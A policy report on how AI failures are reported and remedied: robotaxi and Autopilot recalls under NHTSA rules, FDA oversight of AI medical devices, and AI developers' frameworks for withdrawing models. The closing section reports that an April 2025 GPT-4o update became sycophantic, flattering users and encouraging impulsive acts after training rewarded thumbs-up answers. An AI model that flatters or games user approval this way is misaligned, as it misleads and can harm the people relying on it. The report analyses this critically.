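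The deadline runs from the day the company hears of the crash from any source, even a news story it has not verified. The company doesn't have to decide whether its software was to blame, whereas Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a judgement about cause. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains that the agency chose a broad, objective definition of a crash to limit such judgement calls. The drawback is the number of submissions, which NHTSA expects to be about 9,600 a year, including updates. Many will describe crashes that the software did nothing to cause.

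A report can lead to an investigation within days. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), Waymo told the agency the same day and filed its formal report on 28 January, and NHTSA opened an investigation the day it received that report.

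Investigations begin with a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA asks the company for data and looks for similar incidents. If the evidence still suggests a defect, the agency can move to an engineering analysis, in which it gathers more detailed data and runs its own tests. It can then ask for a recall and, if the company refuses, order one, but companies nearly always agree first. After a recall, NHTSA can open a recall query to check whether the remedy works.

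A company that determines its product has a safety defect must file a recall report within five working days, whether or not NHTSA is investigating. The company normally makes that determination itself, which weakens the deadline. NHTSA can argue that the company should have made the determination sooner, but would have to prove it.

Waymo's recall over collisions with gates and chains shows that a recall can come long after incident reports prompt an investigation. NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2024 after reports of Waymo cars hitting such barriers, and Waymo later told it of nine more collisions. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), all 1,212 cars had the corrected software by 26 December 2024. Waymo's safety board decided on 1 May 2025, 126 days later, to conduct a recall, which it said was to fulfil "relevant regulatory reporting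 obligations".

### What a recall adds to a software update

Most recalls of automated driving systems are over-the-air software updates. The fault is usually in how the software recognises something or reacts to it, so there is no part to replace, and the car already has a mobile connection. Waymo owns its cars, so it has no other owners to notify.

A recall may change nothing in the cars if the company has already sent the update, but it has legal effects that an ordinary update lacks. The company has to describe the defect publicly, count the affected vehicles, explain when it learned of the problem and make the repair for free. Normally it must also report how many vehicles it has repaired, and dealers may not deliver new cars that have the defect.

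A recall also gives the regulator a specific claim to check. NHTSA's current query about Waymo and school buses starts from the company's statement that it had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025. If Waymo had sent the same software as a routine release, perhaps nobody outside the company would have known that date or what the update was supposed to fix.

### Cruise and the incomplete account

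On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise employees met regulators the next day and didn't mention the dragging, though they knew about it. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that the employees had meant to let a video show the dragging, but that a poor internet connection had disrupted the video in some meetings. The company's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

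California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it judged that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide. On 7 November, 36 days after the crash, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles for a software update that would keep a car still after such a collision. Cars with safety drivers had already received the update, and driverless cars were to get it before they returned to service.

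Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar crash with a serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about 5 million driverless miles, so a clean record up to 1 October would have revealed very little about this fault. The crash was the first good evidence of the fault, which is why a full account of the crash was so important.

Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for filing incomplete reports, and $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors for filing a false one. The loss of trust did Cruise far more harm than these payments. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, and Cruise never resumed its driverless service.

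### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, and introduced a fault. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that had stopped for a school bus could now determine that it was in the way and drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

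Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known incident occurred on 22 September. Waymo's monitoring recorded it, but its engineers identified the cause only in October, when they investigated a rise in such incidents. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after media reports of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta. On 30 October a company committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal release schedule. All 3,067 affected cars had it by 17 November, 56 days after the first known incident.

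The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, five of them in November after Waymo had told it of software changes. Some of the cars in the November cases may not yet have received the update. The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were boarding or leaving buses. On 24 November Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so and whether it planned to file a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall eight days later. The company was already analyzing the risk, so the email may not have been decisive. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo would not suspend service in school districts because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

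They did not prevent every violation. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, reports that the assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No" and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers passed the same bus. The software had behaved well until it received the wrong answer, so updating the car's software alone could not have fixed this failure. A recall of a system with remote staff must also cover their training and the information on their screens.

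NHTSA opened its recall query, which covers 2,895 vehicles, on 6 November 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the repair. That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the repair failed, because the fault existed for only about eight weeks before the repair was complete, while the period afterwards covers most of a year. If Waymo cars had illegally passed three school buses a week before the repair, and the repair prevented three quarters of these incidents, there would be 24 incidents before it and 27 in the 36 school weeks after it. Waymo has also added cars, which could increase the number of later incidents.

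Waymo responds that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Later changes may therefore have worked better than the original remedy. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and pursues it, so the absence of citations is weaker evidence than a count from Waymo's own logs.

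### Floods, construction zones and police signals

Waymo acted fastest when it restricted where its cars could drive instead of waiting for a repair. On 20 April 2026 an empty car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. The same day the company barred its cars from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Four days later Waymo decided to recall 3,791 vehicles while it was still developing the final remedy, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA accepted the notification but told Waymo to file an amended report describing that remedy.

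Freeway construction zones proved harder. Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times in April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the cause as software that either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Cars that share software can all make the same unusual mistake in one area on one day, which seven human drivers would rarely do.

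Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA dates the company's report to 12 June, within the five-day limit. Freeway trips began to resume on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

In November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly entered active construction zones. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company then halted freeway driving across the country and filed two more recalls on 19 November. One covers cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from this fault and had no remedy ready. The fault may differ technically from the one in June, but both pose much the same danger to road workers.

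The other recall concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car followed an officer's directions, briefly lost sight of the officer and was then in a collision. The company finished updating its cars on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, Waymo's whole driverless fleet.

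Other robotaxi companies have had similar problems. In December 2025, Amazon's Zoox recalled 332 vehicles because they could cross the centre line near intersections.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's recall of Autopilot was far larger and is harder to evaluate, because the defect concerned how drivers used the system. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after 11 crashes at scenes with emergency vehicles, the earliest in January 2018, and moved to an engineering analysis in June 2022. It concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla did not agree with the analysis but decided on 5 December 2023 to conduct a recall, which it filed on 12 December, five working days later.

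The recall covered about 2.03 million vehicles, nearly every Tesla on US roads. A software update made warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on automatic steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla could install the update remotely on cars it had already sold.

In April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. The same week it opened a recall query into the remedy. The agency had seen further crashes in updated cars. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and inattentive drivers are probably among the least likely to choose stricter supervision. It also noted that a driver could easily reverse that part.

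By May 2024 NHTSA had identified 20 crashes in cars with the update. In a fleet of two million, that count is not enough to tell whether the warnings helped. Investigators would also need to know how far people drove with Autopilot on before and after the update, and whether they looked at the road more. The query was apparently still open at the end of 2025, two years after the recall. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that still requires supervision, after reports that cars had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road.

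### Why some recalls were fast

The time from the first known incident to a repair or restriction ranges from less than a day to almost six years.

| Recall | Vehicles | First known incident | Repair or restriction | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, dragging after a crash | 950 | 2 October 2023 | Driverless service stopped, 26 October 2023 | 24 days |
| Tesla, Autopilot | 2.03 million | January 2018 | Update began, December 2023 | Almost 6 years |
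| Waymo, gates and chains | 1,212 | 4 December 2022 | All cars updated, 26 December 2024 | About 2 years |
| Waymo, school buses | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | All cars updated, 17 November 2025 | 56 days |
| Waymo, flooded roads | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | Driving restricted, 20 April 2026 | Same day |
| Waymo, construction zones | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | All cars updated, 29 June 2026 | 79 days |

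Sending the software took little of this time. Waymo needed 12 days to update its fleet for the school-bus recall and 13 for the construction-zone recall. Almost all the Autopilot delay, including 28 months of investigation, came before Tesla agreed to act. Many recalls of physical products remain incomplete because owners are hard to reach. Over-the-air updates remove much of that difficulty, but they don't help a company and a regulator agree that there is a defect.

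Having one owner also gives Waymo's fleet an advantage over cars owned by Tesla's customers, because Waymo can keep every car off the freeway overnight and passengers cannot switch the restriction off.

State permits gave the authorities their quickest way to stop driverless cars. California's regulator barred Cruise's driverless cars from the state's roads and Waymo's from its freeways without first having to establish a defect under federal law, because a driverless service needs the state's permission to operate. A carmaker that sells driver assistance to the public needs no such permit, so a state has no equivalent way to suspend Autopilot. California's decisions did not bind other states, but both companies extended the halts nationwide.

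Mandatory crash reports helped NHTSA find the collisions with gates and investigate the injury in Santa Monica, but the school-bus investigation began with media reports, and Waymo's own committee reviewed the first construction-zone incidents. The General Order requires companies to report only crashes, and school-bus and construction-zone incidents can happen without a crash. In 2026 NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra burden on companies.

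Checks after the recall were at least as valuable. Without them, the public record would show that Waymo had fixed the school-bus problem in all its cars and that Tesla had dealt with inattentive drivers. But the checks are slow. NHTSA opened the school-bus query almost a year after Waymo had finished the repair, although Austin had reported further violations in January. When a company files a recall, the regulator could shorten this delay by agreeing with it on a measure of success, such as the share of stopped school buses that its cars pass illegally, and by requiring monthly figures.

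### What the crash reports leave out

The reports contain no mileage, so they cannot show a system's crash rate per mile. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism that was not designed for comparing companies. The agency can ask for mileage during an investigation. When it opened the school-bus case, it put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. Waymo knew of 12 citations over roughly seven weeks, or about one per 1.2 million miles. This rate is crude because most of those miles involved no school bus.

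Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they learn about, so the company with the best monitoring can appear to have the most dangerous cars. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation, it noted that Tesla mainly received data automatically from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and that only about 18 percent of police-reported US crashes set off an airbag. A carmaker whose vehicles send no data may learn of even fewer crashes.

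NHTSA also acknowledges that under earlier versions of the order companies sometimes labelled driver assistance as an automated driving system, or the reverse, and it has been working with them on corrections. The 2025 amendment ended the requirement to report some minor crashes, so a fall in reported crashes after June 2025 does not by itself mean that the roads became safer.

The public sees less than NHTSA does. A company may ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. An outsider would most need these details to recognise one software fault in several crashes. Tesla had the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes redacted throughout 2025, while Waymo's were generally public. Bot Mutiny notes that the total number of incidents in the school-bus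 query is hidden, so readers know that most came after the repair but not whether that means 10 or 100.

The system depends most on companies reporting promptly and truthfully. Several commenters on the order in 2026 asked for independent verification of the reports. NHTSA refused, saying that verification would delay early warnings and increase costs, and that it already compares the reports with police records, news stories and complaints. That comparison can reveal a crash that a company failed to report, but it is less likely to reveal what a car did in the seconds after an impact, because the company may hold the only recording.

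Late reports can be a problem even when nobody means to hide anything. In August 2025 NHTSA began an audit of Tesla because many of its crash reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The General Order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to replace it with a permanent regulation, which would reopen the questions of mileage, near misses and verification.

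## What the record of AI medical devices shows

When an AI tool overlooks a tumour on a scan, perhaps nobody will know until the patient falls ill. Yet the US system for monitoring medical devices depends on somebody noticing each death, injury or malfunction. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first two AI devices in 1995, both for cervical-cancer screening. The FDA's list now has at least 1,357 AI devices. Radiology accounts for 78 percent of them, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

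### From a hospital's complaint to a recall

FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* divides the duty to report between hospitals and manufacturers.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Death that a device may have caused | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
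| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Event that needs urgent action to prevent substantial harm | FDA | 5 working days |

If a patient is seriously injured, the hospital can take two weeks to tell the manufacturer, which can take another 30 days to tell the FDA. The agency may therefore first hear of the injury about six weeks after the hospital did.

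A malfunction counts as dangerous if a recurrence would probably cause death or serious injury. Manufacturers must therefore report many near misses, which Article 73 of the EU AI Act leaves out. But they can report only what they hear about, and hospitals do not have to tell them about malfunctions that hurt nobody. If a nurse sees that the triage tool has ranked a septic patient too low and moves the patient up the queue, the hospital does not have to report the episode.

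The reports go into MAUDE, a public database. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system for adverse event reports on all the products it regulates, which was due to replace MAUDE in May. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the new system does not change what companies must submit, so it may make the reports easier to search but will not make them more complete.

Recalls have a separate reporting rule. A manufacturer that repairs or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must tell the FDA within 10 working days of starting, according to FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*. If the agency considers that the device violates the law, it treats the action as a recall, evaluates the health hazard and assigns the recall to Class I (the most serious), II or III. The manufacturer does not have to wait for the classification before acting. Almost all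 recalls are voluntary, and a software update can count as one.

Updates that improve performance without reducing a health risk or remedying a violation are exempt from reporting. The manufacturer first decides whether an update qualifies, and for AI the distinction can be subtle. If the triage company describes version 5.1 as an accuracy improvement, the repair may never appear in the recall database.

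The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices set shorter deadlines. Manufacturers have 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and two for a serious threat to public health. When they take corrective action on devices already on the market, they must send users a safety notice. They must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefits and risks. Reporting trends suits AI better than reporting only individual cases, although someone still has to record the incidents.

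### How often manufacturers recall AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3 percent, in 182 recall events. The study counted each pairing of a recall number and a device as one event, so a single fault could produce several. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 events, and delayed or lost functions for another 44. At the end of the study, 108 of the recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

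About 43 percent of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route, known as 510(k). This route requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but does not require a prospective trial on patients. Some of the early clustering could arise because many AI devices were too new to have had a late recall. But recalls were also more frequent early on in the researchers' survival analysis, which allows for differences in time on the market. About 3.4 percent of devices had a recall in their first year. The rate then fell to about 1.6 percent a year over the next two years and 0.9 percent a year over the two after that.

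Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push listed companies to launch too early. Hardware is another possible explanation, since a scanner with built-in AI has many more parts that can fail than a program that only reads images. The study did not adjust for hardware.

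A newer study suggests that hardware strongly affects whether a device is recalled. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that manufacturers had recalled 43, half of them within 458 days of authorisation. The recall rate was 12.1 percent for devices that combined software and hardware and 2.1 percent for software alone.

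They also found a less certain link between recalls and clinical evidence. Manufacturers had recalled 2.6 percent of devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8 percent of those without one and 7.2 percent of those for which the information was missing. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that devices with missing information had a 39 percent higher risk of recall at any given time. The 95 percent interval ran from a 16 percent reduction to a 3.5-fold increase, so the true effect could be large or nonexistent.

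*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.8 percent of AI devices cleared up to July 2023 had a recall and 5.2 percent had adverse-event reports, both lower than the rates for devices without AI. The AI devices may be safer, since many of them only give a second opinion on an image, or their failures may be harder to notice.

Incident reports seem to have prompted only a minority of the recalls. Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, 14 had a matching report in MAUDE, and 22 had neither a MAUDE report nor a European safety notice. The researchers matched records by company and product name, so they probably missed some matches, but some of the reports they found could have arrived after the recall had begun. Manufacturers presumably found many of the faults through their own testing or through complaints they did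 not have to report.

### What the adverse-event reports contain

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies bacteria and a home blood-glucose meter, account for 594 of the reports, or 63 percent. Their high counts may reflect heavier use or more diligent reporting by their makers rather than greater danger. A platform for monitoring patients' heart rates had only two reports, but both concerned emergency alerts that did not reach the intended recipients.

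None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, so an investigator cannot tell from them whether a tool fails at one hospital or everywhere. Thirty-two percent also gave no date, compared with 22 percent of reports on medical devices in general.

The classifications can also be misleading. Manufacturers labelled 91 percent of the events as malfunctions, 9 percent as injuries and two as deaths, but nothing in the descriptions of the two deaths indicated that the device was involved. In another case, a heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer reported an injury, then traced the error to a human analyst working on the case.

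More recent counts have the same weakness. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list, of which at least 115 mention software, algorithms or programming. The other reports may involve AI that the person reporting did not recognise, or a fault unrelated to AI. At least 16 reports alleged that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one event, and that some of the other reports came from data display problems.

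### The TruDi navigation system

TruDi shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. According to the company, the new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

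TruDi had been on sale for about three years by then. According to Reuters, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in that time. Since the change, it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these injuries, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

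The number of reports rose from fewer than three to about 25 a year. Wider use, publicity or several reports of the same incident could explain some or all of the increase. It is a good reason to investigate, but it cannot show whether the AI caused any of the injuries.

The same surgeon, who received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent through 2024, operated on both stroke patients. Both patients have sued. One alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80 percent accuracy for some of the new technology, and that the surgeon had warned the company about unresolved problems. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and a court order keeps some of the evidence confidential.

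Acclarent denies the claims in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says that the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to the alleged injuries.

The recall records offer other explanations for a wrong location on the screen. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) describes a mismatch between the true and displayed positions of the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, used with one version of the software. RegDataLab's *Z-2507-2024 Class II Ongoing* (2024) and *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025) reproduce the records of two later recalls of TruDi accessories.

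| Recall began | Product | Units | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Navigation software used with a curette | 141 | Software design change |
| July 2024 | Suction instruments | 265 | Incorrect calibration |
| October 2025 | Instrument adapters | 1,198 | Some combinations with the patient tracker may not meet the specified accuracy |

AI is not among the stated causes. A badly calibrated instrument and a faulty algorithm could look the same to a surgeon, and therefore in an incident report. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the recorded scans and tracking data from the operations to run through the software with and without the AI functions.

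In the 2023 recall, Acclarent mailed hospitals a notice telling them to keep their curettes but stop using them with TruDi until they had installed a new software version, and to email a reply form. The FDA put the recall in Class II, the middle of its three classes, although the possible consequences included leaks of cerebrospinal fluid and damage to the skull base. The FDA's record still lists the recall as open.

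### Failures that fit no category

An AI device can do harm without malfunctioning in the ordinary sense. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that tells a patient there is an 80 percent chance of a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the program gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong. Detecting this error requires comparing predictions with outcomes across the whole group, but MAUDE collects cases one by one.

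Gradual loss of accuracy is hard to report for the same reason. A tool can become less accurate because the mix of patients changes (covariate shift) or because the relationship between symptoms and disease changes (concept drift). If a tool's detection rate for a cancer fell from 90 to 85 percent, a hospital with 40 such cancers a year would see six misses instead of four, and each would look like the kind of miss the manufacturer had always warned about.

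A good average can also hide poor results for some patients. If a tool finds 92 percent of cancers in nine tenths of patients but 70 percent in the remaining tenth, its overall rate is still almost 90 percent. Premarket studies often don't reveal such differences. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found clinical studies for 13 recalled devices, but only one gave information by sex and two by age.

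Clinicians also affect which problems get reported. If a radiologist catches the tool's mistake and prevents the harm, the hospital has no duty to report it. If the radiologist unknowingly follows the mistake, the record may look like an ordinary human error. Doctors may ignore a tool they find useless, and Babic and colleagues point out that nobody ordinarily reports poor usability as a malfunction.

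Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers check whether similar patients get similar results and send the FDA quarterly updates when they significantly change a device's training data or the conditions of its use. This would catch some problems before anyone is injured. But a manufacturer may not know that a hospital has started using its tool on different patients, so the updates would also depend on information from hospitals.

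### What the FDA has done about performance in use

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. It is still a draft, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has made finalising it a priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The FDA also plans draft guidance on generative AI.

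On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and detect changes over time (Covington, *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). It also asked about "monitoring triggers and response protocols", which comes close to asking when a fall in accuracy should lead to a recall (In Compliance Magazine, *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). The American Hospital Association replied that monitoring should not be too burdensome and pointed to disparities between hospitals (24x7, *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). If only large teaching hospitals can afford to measure performance, the data will be of little use for judging how the devices perform for patients elsewhere.

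In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026) notes that manufacturers may have to monitor the general-purpose model their product is built on, as well as their own part of the product. A medical chatbot could start giving different answers because another company updated the underlying model.

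The most concrete step is a contract with ECRI, a US patient-safety non-profit, to monitor how AI devices perform in use. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on 3 December. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work two weeks earlier and said ECRI was looking for hospitals to help build an evaluation framework. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that he gave no timetable or contract value. In August, ECRI (2026) also extended its problem-reporting network to AI errors, and it has begun to receive reports.

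None of these steps yet requires manufacturers to measure accuracy after release or to act when accuracy falls. The FDA also has fewer people to do this work. Reuters reports that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the agency's main imaging and software unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025. The health department says the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to other products and is still recruiting.

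### When a hospital switches off a tool itself

A hospital can stop using an AI system long before the manufacturer or the FDA acts. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis-warning model made by Epic, a medical-records company, because the pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients and the model was raising false alerts. The software had not broken, and it might have worked acceptably at a hospital with different patients.

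A hospital that does this must decide in advance who can take which actions. Health Data Management distinguishes between overriding a single result, suspending the tool across a unit and deciding that it is safe to bring back. A surgeon has to be able to ignore a navigation display immediately, but one surgeon's bad experience may not justify removing the display from every operating room.

The hospital also needs evidence to act on. Schabacker warns that requiring a clinician to look at each AI-assisted X-ray does not show how often clinicians catch serious errors. The hospital could check this by having a second radiologist read a random sample of images without the AI's answer and comparing the results.

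There is little public record when a hospital switches off an AI tool. US rules require the hospital to tell the FDA only if the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and some software that supports clinical decisions is not legally a medical device. If 12 of the triage company's 400 hospitals turned off version 5 in the same month, each might think it was the only one with the problem. The company could see the pattern if its contracts required hospitals to report shutdowns and the reasons for them.

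## When companies pull their own models and chatbots

Most chatbots fall outside the rules on car crashes and medical devices, so their developers usually decide whether to withdraw them. The largest developers publish safety frameworks for handling severe risks. These frameworks contain detailed conditions for releasing a model but much less about withdrawing one already in use.

### What developers have promised

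Anthropic once made the clearest promise to withdraw a model. Under the version of its policy that applied from May 2025, Anthropic would "de-deploy the model" if the model needed stronger safeguards and the company could provide neither those nor an adequate stopgap. Customers would get a less capable model until the safeguards were ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve stopgaps. If several were safe enough, Anthropic would choose the one that changed its customers' experience least. The policy required prompt action but set no deadline in days.

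Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, in what it calls a "comprehensive rewrite" (Anthropic, 2026). The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and has no clause on removing a released model. Instead, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months on whether the benefits of its released models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If their case depends heavily on rival models posing similar risks, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

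Anthropic made the change because a developer that paused alone could leave the market to less careful rivals. This is a better argument against halting all development than against removing one faulty model, because a company that goes back to its previous model stays in the market. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause even where the policy doesn't require one. It also has a separate framework for complying with California's law, and says this framework covers how it responds to safety incidents.

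OpenAI's promises also mostly concern release. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI promised not to deploy very capable models until it had built sufficient safeguards. An internal group advises on this, and the company's leadership decides. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that in August 2026 the company began rewriting the framework after concluding that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for hacking ability.

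A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company investigates and contains incidents but gives no condition or deadline for removing a model. It does commit OpenAI to recording the foreseeable conditions under which a model's risks might no longer be acceptable. These could serve as triggers for removal, but outsiders cannot hold the company to them unless it publishes them.

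xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has the most explicit shutdown trigger now in force. Under the framework it adopted on 30 June (xAI, 2026), the company "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if leaving it on would "materially and unjustifiably" make a risk more likely. The word "may" leaves the decision to xAI, and the framework does not specify who would make it or how quickly.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting deployment in the policies of eight of twelve companies, including Google DeepMind and Meta but not, at the time, xAI. These conditions mainly concern plans to release a model. Meta, for example, promised to stop development if it could not reduce a critical risk. A promise to remove the open-weight models it had already released would have had little effect.

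The EU's Code of Practice goes further than most company policies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises Measure 4.2, under which signatories base decisions about developing, releasing and using a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, the Code's remedies include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model as necessary. But each signatory judges for itself what is acceptable, and the measure sets no deadline for removal. Meta declined to sign the Code. xAI signed its safety chapter and copies much of the measure into its own framework, but replaces withdrawal and recall with tiered access and extra controls.

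| Document | What would lead to removal | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 (replaced) | Required safeguards missing and no adequate stopgap | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve stopgaps | "Promptly" |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No specific condition | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | No published condition | Not specified for removal | None |
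| xAI, June 2026 | Running the system would unjustifiably raise a risk | Not named | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risk not acceptable | The signatory | None |

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave the only rollback time in hours. It told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this in the past year, though this was not a promise to do so. It also reported having a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster.

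Most of these frameworks deal with catastrophes such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Their triggers would hardly have applied to the best-known cases in which companies pulled a product, which involved flattery, hate speech, sexual images and unsafe advice to children.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree with people). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

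OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked useful on their own. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

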